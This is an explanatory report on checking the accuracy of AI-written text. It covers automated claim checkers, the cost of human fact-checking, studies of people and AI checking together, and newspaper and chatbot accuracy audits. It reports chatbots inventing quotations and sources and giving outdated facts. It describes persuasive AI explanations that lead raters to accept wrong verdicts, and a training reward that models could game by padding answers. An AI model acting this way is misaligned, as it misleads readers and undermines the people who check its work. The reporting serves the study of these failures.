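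Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts on individual claims. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. VeriScore's verdicts matched their joint view on 84% of the claims, while the two people agreed with each other on 78%. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but 65% of those it had rejected. The texts came from a small model, and half of the sampled claims were ones VeriScore had rejected, so the percentages would change in a newsroom. Still, an editor with such a program could reasonably start with the rejected claims and expect about a third of the warnings to be groundless.

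A checker's results can also vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them, so one run could list a claim that another missed.

High agreement between two programs is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. VeriFastScore's scores correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's, but Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on VeriScore's verdicts, so it learned to reproduce them, including some of the mistakes. Of the individual claims, VeriFastScore gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66%, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%.

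### What a web search cannot settle

Decompose-and-verify tests whether a claim matches the evidence the program found, not whether the claim is true. Websites may repeat a mistake, as the nine outlets did when they kept reporting Volodymyr Volovodyuk's death after AP had corrected the story. Min and colleagues found a small case in Wikipedia. A table on a film director's page correctly listed one award for a debut film, but the text said there had been several, and PerplexityAI copied the claim in the text.

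Machine-written pages make this worse. If a model invents an opening date for the Mill Road library and a website publishes it, the next checker to search for the date may find that page and accept the date as correct. A program also has to exclude the article it is checking from its search results, because that article may already be online.

News creates a further difficulty, because its purpose is to publish what nobody has published yet. Suppose a reporter learns from a confidential council memo that the Harwick library building is going to a developer. A web search finds nothing, so the program labels the claim unsupported, as it would if a language model had made it up. Amatya and colleagues point out that a true claim gets the same label as a false one when the search finds no support for it. When they checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell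 by about 20 points.

A newsroom can partly solve this by giving the program the newsroom's files. With the memo, the council's minutes and a recording of the interview, the program can check the claim much as a magazine checker would. The check then depends on the reporter having kept good records, and the program still can't find out whether the memo is genuine.

Other sentences may not be checked at all. VeriScore excludes personal experiences and subjective opinions from its definition of a verifiable claim, so it would probably skip a sentence about the mood inside the library. That is reasonable for a program that relies on a search engine, but it leaves "on author" details unchecked when a machine-written article has no author to vouch for them.

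A text can have a precision of 1, with every claim supported, and still mislead. An article might report the fall in the Harwick library's lending but leave out the cut in its opening hours. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sentence-by-sentence method only partly deals with meaning that runs across a whole text. A publisher can ask a model to read the complete article and suggest what is missing, and the suggestions may well include the opening hours. But an editor would still have to follow them up, and there is no score, like the percentage of supported claims, to show whether anything else is missing.

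Padding can also inflate a factuality score. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long answers they examined, and VeriScore gave credit for them. When they excluded irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points. One training method rewarded supported claims so heavily that a model could increase its reward by adding facts nobody had asked for. A publisher that judged its writing program by such a score might get longer articles that are no more accurate.

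### What professional fact-checkers think

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) is based on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, conducted between May and September 2025. Their employers, all members of the International Fact-Checking Network, operate in 41 countries. The interviews were part of a larger project on AI in fact-checking, and this paper focuses on Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. In June 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes as well, with people still rating them.

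Many of the fact-checkers already used AI to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks of the same claim. One called it "part of the solution to deal with misinformation at scale". They thought it could also draft notes and combine several volunteers' contributions into one.

They were much more wary of using AI to determine what is true. They had seen AI tools make up sources and citations, and write persuasively even when wrong. One worried that because companies build these systems in one part of the world and use them everywhere, the systems misread local questions and then guess at answers. Another expressed the common view: "AI can assist, but human judgment should guide the final decision."

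Many favoured dividing the work by difficulty and risk. Volunteers, with help from AI, would handle simple cases such as an old photograph presented as new. Professionals would investigate claims that are disputed, need expertise or could cause harm. Bozkurt and colleagues used these views to develop a model in which AI sorts the incoming posts and decides who should look at them. This gives the AI more power than it may seem, because no expert will see a dangerous claim that it mistakes for a trivial one.

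Interviews can show what fact-checkers have experienced and what they fear, but not how often AI checkers are wrong. The fact-checkers also have a stake in the answer, since platforms have been replacing their work with cheaper systems, and they were interviewed before the models of 2026 appeared. Still, the failures they describe match the measurements fairly well. A program without local sources will search badly, and experiments by Usmanova and colleagues show that bad search results can make a model's verdicts worse.

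Bozkurt and colleagues do not discuss checking AI-written articles, so applying their findings there is an inference. A fact-checker can only add a note to a false post that has already been published, whereas a publisher can hold back a machine-written article until somebody has looked at the doubtful claims. That makes human review easier to require, though a person who works with an AI checker may come to rely on it too much.

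### When a program can check the whole argument

Most of these difficulties don't apply to mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). No group of mathematicians could have read all 722 closely in a day.

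The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, so nobody had to check those by hand. Such proofs are written in a formal language, such as that of the program Lean. Lean tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A wrong sign will normally cause a rejection.

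Checking a proof in Lean differs from decompose-and-verify in almost every way. Lean needs no search engine, because the proof contains all the evidence. It checks whether each step is valid rather than estimating how likely the step is to be right, and the result is the same every time. If every step is valid, the conclusion is too. Readers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or know which model it was.

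People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the manuscript, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. Any claims in the introduction that a problem was open or that a method is new also need ordinary checking. The other 55%, nearly 400 manuscripts, came without such code and needed expert readers or a later translation into a formal language.

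A program can check a few of the statements in a news article by calculation. It can confirm that a library that opened in 1913 and closed in 2026 was open for 113 years, or that a vote of six to three adds up to nine votes. But no calculation can show that the library opened in 1913, so somebody has to find a record from the time and decide whether to believe it.

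## How much text a human checker can cover

Checkers need time to find a record and decide whether to believe it, and a few magazines have written down how much. The science magazine Discover gave its checkers targets from three or four hours for a 235-word item to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature, according to Borel's 2018 survey of science journalism. At the rate for features, a checker covers 124 words an hour, or about 5,000 in a 40-hour week.

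### What a full check costs

Editors told Borel's team that they paid checkers an average of $27.76 an hour. The checkers the team interviewed reported an average of $34.27, perhaps because they were more experienced. Multiplying these rates by Discover's targets gives a rough price in 2018 dollars.

| Text | Hours per thousand words | Cost per thousand words |
|---|---|---|
| 3,100-word feature | 8.1 | $224–$276 |
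| 235-word item | 12.8–17.0 | $354–$583 |

The estimate assumes that checkers use all the time they are allowed and that one magazine's targets are typical. It leaves out the hours that writers, editors and lawyers spend answering the checker, so the total staff time is higher. Short items take more time per word, probably because a call to a source takes about as long for a short story as for a long one.

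If AP's 2,000 stories a day average 500 words each, checking them at Discover's rate for features would take about 8,000 hours a day. That would require 1,000 checkers working eight-hour shifts and cost roughly $250,000 a day.

A narrower check is much cheaper. The freelancers who checked biographies for Min and colleagues cost $27 to $36 per thousand words, about an eighth of the magazine price, but they only compared the text with Wikipedia and made no phone calls.

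Some checkers say the internet has made even a full check faster. Stephanie Fairyington interviewed eight research editors for Columbia Journalism Review's *In the era of fake news, where have all the fact-checkers gone?* (2018). Cathy Garrard, who ran research at Redbook and Woman's Day, could check two or three articles in a day, whereas checkers once handled three or four for an entire issue. Robert Scheffler of Esquire said a team of seven would now have nothing to do.

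Part of this gain comes from accepting weaker evidence. Another editor recalled that checkers used to phone Harvard to confirm that somebody had graduated, whereas now they may rely on the person's LinkedIn page. Checking the page takes seconds, but the person claiming the degree wrote it.

### What magazines did when checking became too expensive

Few outlets pay for full checks. In October 2017, Deborah Blum, who later commissioned Borel's survey, asked 25 science editors at a workshop whether they regularly worked with fact-checkers. About six raised their hands, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *New study gives State of the Union on science fact-checking* (2018).

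Large American magazines had begun cutting back on fact-checking two decades earlier. In the autumn of 1996 Newsweek offered its checkers a buyout or a new job as "reporter-researchers", who checked parts of stories while also reporting and occasionally writing. Poynter (2012) first reported that Time had closed its research department too, then corrected the article. Time had started checking fewer stories and relying more on authors to check their own work, but it kept some full-time checkers. Craig Silverman, who wrote the article, had repeated the mistake from his own book without checking it again.

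Newsweek denied that its change was about money. Marta Dorion, then Time's chief of reporters, called Time's cutback "entirely budgetary" and said in 1997 that it had already led to bad errors that the old system would have prevented.

In May 1997 a special issue of Newsweek told parents that five-month-old babies could feed themselves zwieback, a hard toasted bread, and chunks of raw carrot. Either could choke a baby, and the magazine recalled several hundred thousand copies. According to its spokesperson, a copy editor introduced the error while working on two articles at once. A separate checker would have caught it only by reading the page after the copy editor had finished, so the editor's workload may have contributed as much as the lack of separate checkers.

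The web brought much more text to check. For *Where Do Facts Matter?* (2018), Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin interviewed research editors in early 2016 at 11 American magazines with strong reputations for checking. Most of the magazines had only a half or a third as many checkers as before. The magazines still checked everything in print, though some did so less thoroughly. Three checked no online stories, five checked only long investigations online, and three did a shortened check of online stories, mainly of names, dates and similar details.

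Magazines checked their web articles less than their print articles, even though the web had the larger audience. Mother Jones, for example, had a print circulation of about 215,000 and 1.3 million website visitors a month. The web got less checking because magazines still charged more for print advertisements and could correct a web page later.

Borel's survey seems to contradict this, because 68% of digital outlets and 66% of print outlets said they had formal fact-checking. But Borel compared different outlets, including digital magazines built around long features, while Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin compared the print and web sides of the same magazines. Borel's interviews also suggested that fact-checking differed more between long features and quick news than between print and digital.

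Outlets checked aggregated content, stories assembled from other outlets' reporting, even less. In 2018, 39% of the outlets in Borel's survey published it. About half of those did not check it, and another 19% confirmed only basics such as names and dates. Such stories are also easy to hand to a language model. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that the site tried using AI to write 150-word news summaries, and an error got through despite its safeguards.

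Us Weekly's website is an extreme case. It had two research editors on staff, three freelance checkers and another for weekends. American Media bought the magazine in 2017 and kept one checker for the site, which published about 60 posts a day. That would have allowed eight minutes per post in an eight-hour day. The company let that checker go within four months. Fairyington, who reports this, lost a job in the same takeover, but the arithmetic supports her view that the task was impossible.

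The New Yorker instead expanded its checking. It had 17 checkers in early 2018, when a team of four handled the website and gave only some stories a full check. By March 2025 the department had grown to 30 and covered nearly everything. A magazine with about 1.3 million subscribers and a reputation for accuracy can justify that expense more easily than a free website. Even there, McIntosh writes, "a checker has to prioritise."

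### Deciding what to check first

Journalists borrow the medical word "triage" for deciding which text or claims get scarce checking time. Lori Segal, who oversaw checking at Allure and Teen Vogue, used it to describe work on two websites that together published at least 55 posts a day. Her team focused on legal problems, sensitive information and basic facts. If they could not confirm something quickly, they cut it.

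Newsrooms in these accounts most often use legal risk to decide what to check. An accusation against a named person gets a full check or goes to a lawyer, while a film listing may get neither. This protects the publisher but can leave readers exposed to harmful errors. Newsweek's advice about carrots accused nobody, so a checker looking only for libel would have let it through.

Potential harm to readers is a separate reason to check. Health News Review, a website that assessed medical journalism, documented cases in which misreported studies hurt patients. One couple spent their life savings on opening a clinic in a last attempt to treat the husband's type 1 diabetes. Checkers need to verify more than the names and numbers in medical stories. A treatment that reduces cases from two in 100 people to one in 100 cuts the risk by 50%, but a reader who sees only that percentage may expect far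 more from it.

Work by an unfamiliar writer also calls for more checking, because an editor has less reason to trust it. In 2018, the New Yorker's web team gave priority to new writers as well as sensitive pieces. The science magazine Undark also considered a writer's experience and whether it had worked with that writer before. The closest equivalent for machine-written text would be a new model, or an old one writing about an unfamiliar subject.

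Under time pressure, checkers tend to concentrate on what they can check fastest. One magazine in Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin's study had an "express" procedure for names, titles, dates, calculations and quotations. These checks are useful, but an older study suggests that most problems lie elsewhere. For that study, Shapiro spent five weeks in 1986 and 1987 watching 13 checkers work on 15 stories at two newsmagazines and a sports magazine, and recorded what they stopped to check.

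| Kind of statement | Share of the checkers' questions | Judged to be fine |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 16% | 80% |
| Relatively objective | 35% | 78% |
| Less objective | 24% | 53% |
| Subjective, such as inferences and generalisations | 25% | 43% |

Multiplying the columns puts about 70% of the problems in the bottom two rows and only 9% in the top one. The figures cover statements that made a checker pause, and a problem could be a weak inference or an error. Even so, a newsroom that checks only names and dates will miss most of the problems these checkers found.

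A checker can rank claims by multiplying the chance that each is false by the harm the error would do, then dividing by the minutes needed to check it. Suppose a story says that the Harwick library opened in 1913 and that a councillor took money from a developer. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false. A wrong year does one unit of harm and takes two minutes to check, for a score of 0.025. A false accusation does 100 units and takes an hour, for a score of 0.083. The accusation should come first even though it takes thirty times as long. The numbers are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to choose a claim only because it is easy to check.

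### A million claims

Automated checkers can do the first round of triage by flagging claims that look false. Suppose a publisher's AI systems write a million claims, 5% of them false, and an automated checker catches 90% of the false claims but also wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 45,000 | 47,500 | 92,500 |
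| Passed | 5,000 | 902,500 | 907,500 |

The checker wrongly flags only one true claim in twenty, but true claims outnumber false ones 19 to 1, so just over half of its flags are false alarms.

If each flag takes five minutes, people would need about 7,700 hours to check all the flags. That would take thirty full-time checkers more than six weeks and cost $214,000 to $264,000 at average 2018 rates. Checking all one million claims at the same speed would take 83,000 hours, so the program removes about nine-tenths of the work. Five minutes is enough for many web searches, but not for finding the lawyer in a disputed resignation or getting a council to release a memo.

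The invented Harwick paragraph about the library's last day contained 11 claims in 61 words. If that is typical, a million claims would fill about 11,000 stories of 500 words, or between five and six days of AP's output. Each story would have about eight flags and take 42 minutes of a person's time. There would still be 5,000 missed errors, or nearly one for every two stories.

Real checkers may do worse than the one in this example. The next table applies the results for ElementCheck, the program that Wang and colleagues tested on AI-written answers, to the same million claims. The table treats their "unsupported" sentences as false claims, which is only roughly right.

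| Automated checker | Errors missed | False alarms | Hours at five minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5,000 | 47,500 | 7,700 |
| ElementCheck with GPT-4o mini | 21,950 | 128,250 | 13,000 |
| ElementCheck with GPT-5.1 | 10,100 | 313,500 | 29,500 |

GPT-5.1 misses less than half as many errors as GPT-4o mini but gives human checkers more than twice as much work. A publisher with few staff might reasonably choose GPT-4o mini for routine copy and GPT-5.1 for medical stories.

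As the writing program improves, it makes fewer errors, but a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If only 1% of the million claims were false, the checker in the first example would raise 58,500 flags, and 85% of them would be false alarms.

These calculations also assume that people judge every flag correctly. If they get only four out of five right, they will dismiss 9,000 of the 45,000 correct warnings, and the number of errors that reach readers will rise from 5,000 to 14,000. They will also reject 9,500 true claims.

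### When people and AI check together

A person and a program can be more accurate together than either alone if they make different mistakes. Researchers call this complementarity. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Experienced raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

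The researchers' AI checker used decompose-and-verify and also selected quotations from the pages it found. It checked each sentence 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and were not selected for skill at fact-checking. They took between two and a half and five minutes per sentence, depending on the round, so five minutes per flag is a reasonable allowance for this kind of work.

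Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the human majority. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, overall accuracy was 91.3%.

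That last figure means about 167 wrong verdicts, compared with 236 from the AI alone. This is a worthwhile improvement, but Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it might work less well on new ones. The raters who saw the evidence could also have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, when raters had had more practice, the combination reached 90.3% without the raters getting any AI help, so practice probably explains part of the gain.

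The improvement also depended on having several people judge each sentence. Given the evidence, individual raters were right on 75% of the difficult sentences, and their majority vote was right on 85%. If five people voted on every flag in the million-claim example, the work would increase from 7,700 hours to 38,500.

### Displays that lead people to trust a wrong verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI's work to show people. They assigned raters to different displays and compared their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences with that of unaided raters.

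| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| The verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate | Less accurate |
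| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The full explanation helped raters most when the AI was right, bringing their accuracy to about 86%. It also misled them most when the AI was wrong, because they followed its well-argued mistakes. Showing the confidence score didn't prevent this, even though the AI's confidence on these sentences was low and the researchers had warned raters that its verdicts could be wrong.

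Only the display of search results and quotations significantly improved raters' accuracy overall. Raters who saw it still had to reach their own verdict, and the quotations may have helped even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The opposing arguments neither misled raters nor helped them. They were twice as long as the next longest display, so some raters may have ignored them.

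The benefit faded with practice. Unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, across all the sentences. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made raters less accurate than unassisted ones. Professional checkers have far more practice than these raters, so a newsroom should test any such display on its own staff before relying on it.

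A queue of only flagged claims creates a further problem because the person knows that the program rated every one false, even if the screen shows only evidence. Jain and colleagues avoided this by selecting sentences on which the AI was uncertain, whichever way it leaned. A newsroom could do the same, or include some unflagged claims in the queue.

### Newer experiments

Two later studies found much smaller gains from combining people and AI. Both share an author, Rishub Jain, with the DeepMind paper. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and sending some of them to people according to confidence raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions.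 The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions people should take, because it was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. People did not become significantly better at noticing when the model was wrong.

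*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including factual questions and questions about unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. But the methods tested for choosing between the two did slightly worse on average than always using whichever was better overall.

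Groups that had help from the AI were also less useful as a check on it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw three suggested answers, in random order and without confidence scores, were right only 20.6% of the time. When the model's first choice was wrong, a correct answer was sometimes among the three, but people seldom picked it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove the help caused the difference. The suggestions also came from a version of Sonnet without web search, which may explain part of a 26-point fall in accuracy on one set of factual questions.

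The DeepMind experiment probably worked better because its AI checker's confidence scores were a fairly good indication of when it was likely to be wrong. A newsroom can test its own program by having people check a batch of claims and seeing whether the program's mistakes cluster among its low-confidence verdicts. If they don't, sending people the uncertain claims will save little work.

Even a program that estimates its own uncertainty well makes some mistakes with high confidence. In the DeepMind experiment, people saw only the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. The published accuracy figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors were among the other 1,638 sentences, for which the combined system accepted the AI's judgment without human review.

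## How many errors get through, and how to measure them

Jain and colleagues could count the errors their AI checker missed because experienced raters had already labelled every sentence. A newsroom has no such labels, so it knows only about the errors somebody caught, and a false claim that everyone missed looks just like a true one. To estimate the number of missed errors, somebody has to recheck text that has already passed.

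### Asking the people in the story

Researchers have measured errors in newspapers since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in the stories, asking what was wrong. Of the 591 that came back, 46% had at least one error.

Later researchers followed this method, the accuracy survey, closely enough to allow rough comparisons. Scott Maier compiled the American results for a 2005 paper, and Jonathan Stray reproduces them in a blog post on measuring the accuracy of news.

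| Researcher | Year | Stories with errors | Errors per story | Stories returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown | 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry | 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
| Blankenburg | 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall | 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier | 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

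The 61% in the last row includes subjective errors, which are statements that are technically correct but misleading, such as an exaggeration or a quotation out of context. If only factual errors count, the figure is 48%.

The rise from 46% to 61% is therefore weak evidence that newspapers got worse. Researchers began to separate factual from subjective errors only in 1967, according to *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019). Charnley's most common category was errors of "meaning", some of which Maier would probably have called subjective. The fairest modern equivalent of Charnley's 46% is between 48% and 61%.

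Summaries of the 2005 survey also disagree about its size. Maier mailed 4,800 questionnaires and got 3,287 back, but Porlezza's table gives the number mailed as the number of stories.

*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the survey with regional newspapers in both countries and compared the results with Maier's.

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
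|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Questionnaires sent | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questionnaires returned | 3,287 | 504 | 154 |
| Stories with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Stories with a subjective error | 47% | 56% | 56% |
| Average severity of factual errors (1 = minor, 7 = major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The researchers had expected Italy to have the highest rate. They suggest that editing may explain part of the Swiss result, since at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story before publication, while European reporters tend to review one another's work. But Swiss sources may have been stricter. They reported more errors than American sources, yet rated them as milder and trusted their newspapers more. We can't determine from an accuracy survey alone whether a high error rate comes from careless newspapers or demanding sources.

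### What sources can and cannot judge

The people in a story know things that no editor can look up, such as what they said and how old they are, but they also have their own interests. Misquotation was the most common factual error reported in the American survey, at 21% of stories, and it is the complaint that most needs independent checking. Some of the reported misquotations may be accurate quotations that the speakers regretted. New Yorker checkers don't read quotations back to speakers for the same reason.

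Sources also seldom blame themselves. When Porlezza and colleagues asked what had caused the errors, sources blamed the reporter's failure to understand the subject in about a quarter of cases, and wrong information from a source in less than 2%. In a 1982 study by William Tillinghast, reporters disputed many of the complaints about their own stories. Tillinghast concluded that much of what people perceive as error is a difference of opinion. William Blankenburg found a bias in the other direction, with sources less critical of reporters they knew personally.

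The survey can miss errors too. A council leader can confirm her own remarks, but she may not know whether the story gives the right age for a protester. Nobody knows what the people who did not reply would have reported. If all the missing American stories were free of factual errors, the rate would fall from 48% to 33%, and if all of them contained such errors, it would rise to 65%. Neither extreme is likely. The same calculation for Italy gives a range of 8% to 93%, and Porlezza and colleagues rightly call the Italian results exploratory.

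Another method is to compare each story with official records. This removes the source's self-interest, but much of what a story reports has no official record. Irish researchers tried both approaches in 2009. They checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, or 54%, which is close to the rate sources report elsewhere. This suggests that the surveys reflect real errors and not just sources' grievances.

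Most of the errors are small. American sources gave factual errors an average severity of 2.8 out of 7, and in the Irish survey only 3.4% of 134 sources rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. Measuring the share of stories with any error treats a misspelled street name the same as a false accusation.

Leaving out subjective errors would make the results tidier but less useful. The most common complaint was that a story lacked essential information, which American sources said of 28% of stories. Sources' distrust of a story was also more strongly linked to the severity of its subjective errors than to the severity of its factual ones. A survey of the Harwick library story that counted only wrong names and numbers would miss the cut in opening hours.

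### Twenty-three corrections for 1,220 stories

Maier then looked at what ten newspapers did about their errors. The follow-up covered only factual errors, such as wrong names and addresses. According to Slate, about 69% of 3,600 sources returned the questionnaire, and they reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories.

That is about half the stories, but a far smaller share of the claims. Sources reported roughly one error per story. A 500-word story would contain about 90 claims if it were as dense as the invented paragraph about the library's last day, so about 1.2% of the claims would be wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because a source can judge only some of the claims. Still, a newspaper could have errors in half its stories and get almost 99% of its claims right, so anyone comparing it with an AI system has to use the same unit for both.

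The newspapers corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories, or 1.9%. Maier's own account, in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, breaks this down by whether the source had complained:

| | Flawed stories | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source reported the error | 130 | 4 | 3.1% |
| The source did not report it | 1,090 | 19 | 1.7% |

Only four of 130 requests led to a correction, so complaining seems to have made little difference, although four corrections are too few to be sure. The long-run rate for reported errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, and even 8% would be a poor result for people who had taken the trouble to contact the paper. Some of the requests may have been unjustified, since the study took the sources' word for what was wrong, but that is unlikely to explain 126 refusals. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) adds that front-page stories and stories with many errors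 seemed more likely to get a correction, but 23 cases are too few to establish this.

Most sources never complained. Many thought the error too small to matter, and some thought a correction would do little good or feared the newspaper would retaliate. But most American editors and reporters told other researchers that a correction "always" follows when somebody detects an error.

The number of corrections an outlet publishes therefore depends on how many errors it makes, how many of those it learns about, and how many of those it is willing to admit. The total can be very misleading, as a comparison of two invented newsrooms shows.

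| | Newsroom A | Newsroom B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors published | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share it learns about | 50% | 5% |
| Share of those it corrects | 80% | 40% |
| Corrections | 40 | 20 |

Newsroom B makes ten times as many errors as Newsroom A but publishes half as many corrections. A reader who judged them by their corrections pages would wrongly conclude that Newsroom B is more accurate.

Real outlets show the same effect. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy on finding and correcting mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Its reporting had surely not worsened enough to explain a roughly twentyfold rise in the monthly rate. The New York Times went from an average of one correction a day in 1982 to nearly nine in 2004. Its public editor later complained about the number of misspelled names in its corrections, but Slate's columnist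 thought the total showed rigour, because the paper was asking readers to report errors. The columnist's reading is more plausible, though neither had a separate count of errors that could settle the question.

AP's 149 corrections in a month have the same limitation, and so would a chatbot provider's tally of user complaints. A falling number could mean that the product has improved or that people have stopped reporting its mistakes.

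### Journalists grade chatbots

An audit avoids this problem because the auditors choose what to examine before anyone complains. The largest audit of AI answers about the news is BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries.

The organisers chose 30 questions that people had actually typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had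 written them. They looked for five kinds of problem:

- **Accuracy:** wrong facts, or quotations that differ from the source.
- **Sourcing:** missing or irrelevant sources, or sources that do not support the claim.
- **Opinion and fact:** somebody's view presented as established.
- **Editorialising:** a judgement that the assistant added and attributed to the broadcaster.
- **Context:** too little information for a non-expert to understand the answer.

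For each one, the journalist recorded no issue, some issues or a significant issue. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers. Significant sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. When minor issues are included, 81% of answers had at least one issue.

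Some of the mistakes were simple. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Perplexity produced three quotations about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham. Two appeared to be invented, and the third had altered wording. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A program that only compared this claim with the cited page might well have passed it.

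The headline figure depends heavily on which problems it includes. The last column of the next table comes from the counts in the report's appendix and leaves out errors in quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

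Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracy. Its main fault was failing to show where its claims came from. This doesn't make the claims wrong, but it leaves readers with no source to start checking from.

The results also depend on which questions are asked. 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An audit with more questions like the second would have reported a much lower overall rate. The organisers did not pick questions to make the assistants fail. They had to settle the list early, so it probably included fewer breaking stories than people ask about in practice.

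On the general question about factual accuracy, the appendix shows that journalists found significant problems in 17% of answers and minor ones in another 31%. The total, 48%, is the same as the share of American newspaper stories in which Maier's sources found a factual error. This is a coincidence and does not show that chatbots are as accurate as newspapers. A journalist could check the whole answer, whereas a source mostly knew about one part of the story. The texts also differed in length and subject, and the assistants could draw on existing reporting.

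The audit has its own weaknesses. Broadcasters are not neutral judges of products that may take their audience, and the journalists knew they were grading an AI, though not which one. The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every significant issue to confirm that the evidence supported it. This would have removed false alarms, but the teams did not describe a similar recheck of the answers that journalists had passed. If graders overlooked problems, the published rates are too low. Regrading a random sample of the answers that passed would have shown by how much.

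Only the BBC had taken part in an earlier round, which used answers from December 2024. Its share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round had included some paid versions and the second used only free ones. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but a drop of that size could be due to chance, given 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other.

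The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although they describe systems that their makers have since replaced. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a more recent, narrower test, for which NPR and NewsGuard built questions around false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging, but resisting known propaganda is a different task from answering an ordinary question about tariffs, so the test does not provide a replacement for the EBU's outdated 45%.

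### How much a clean sample proves

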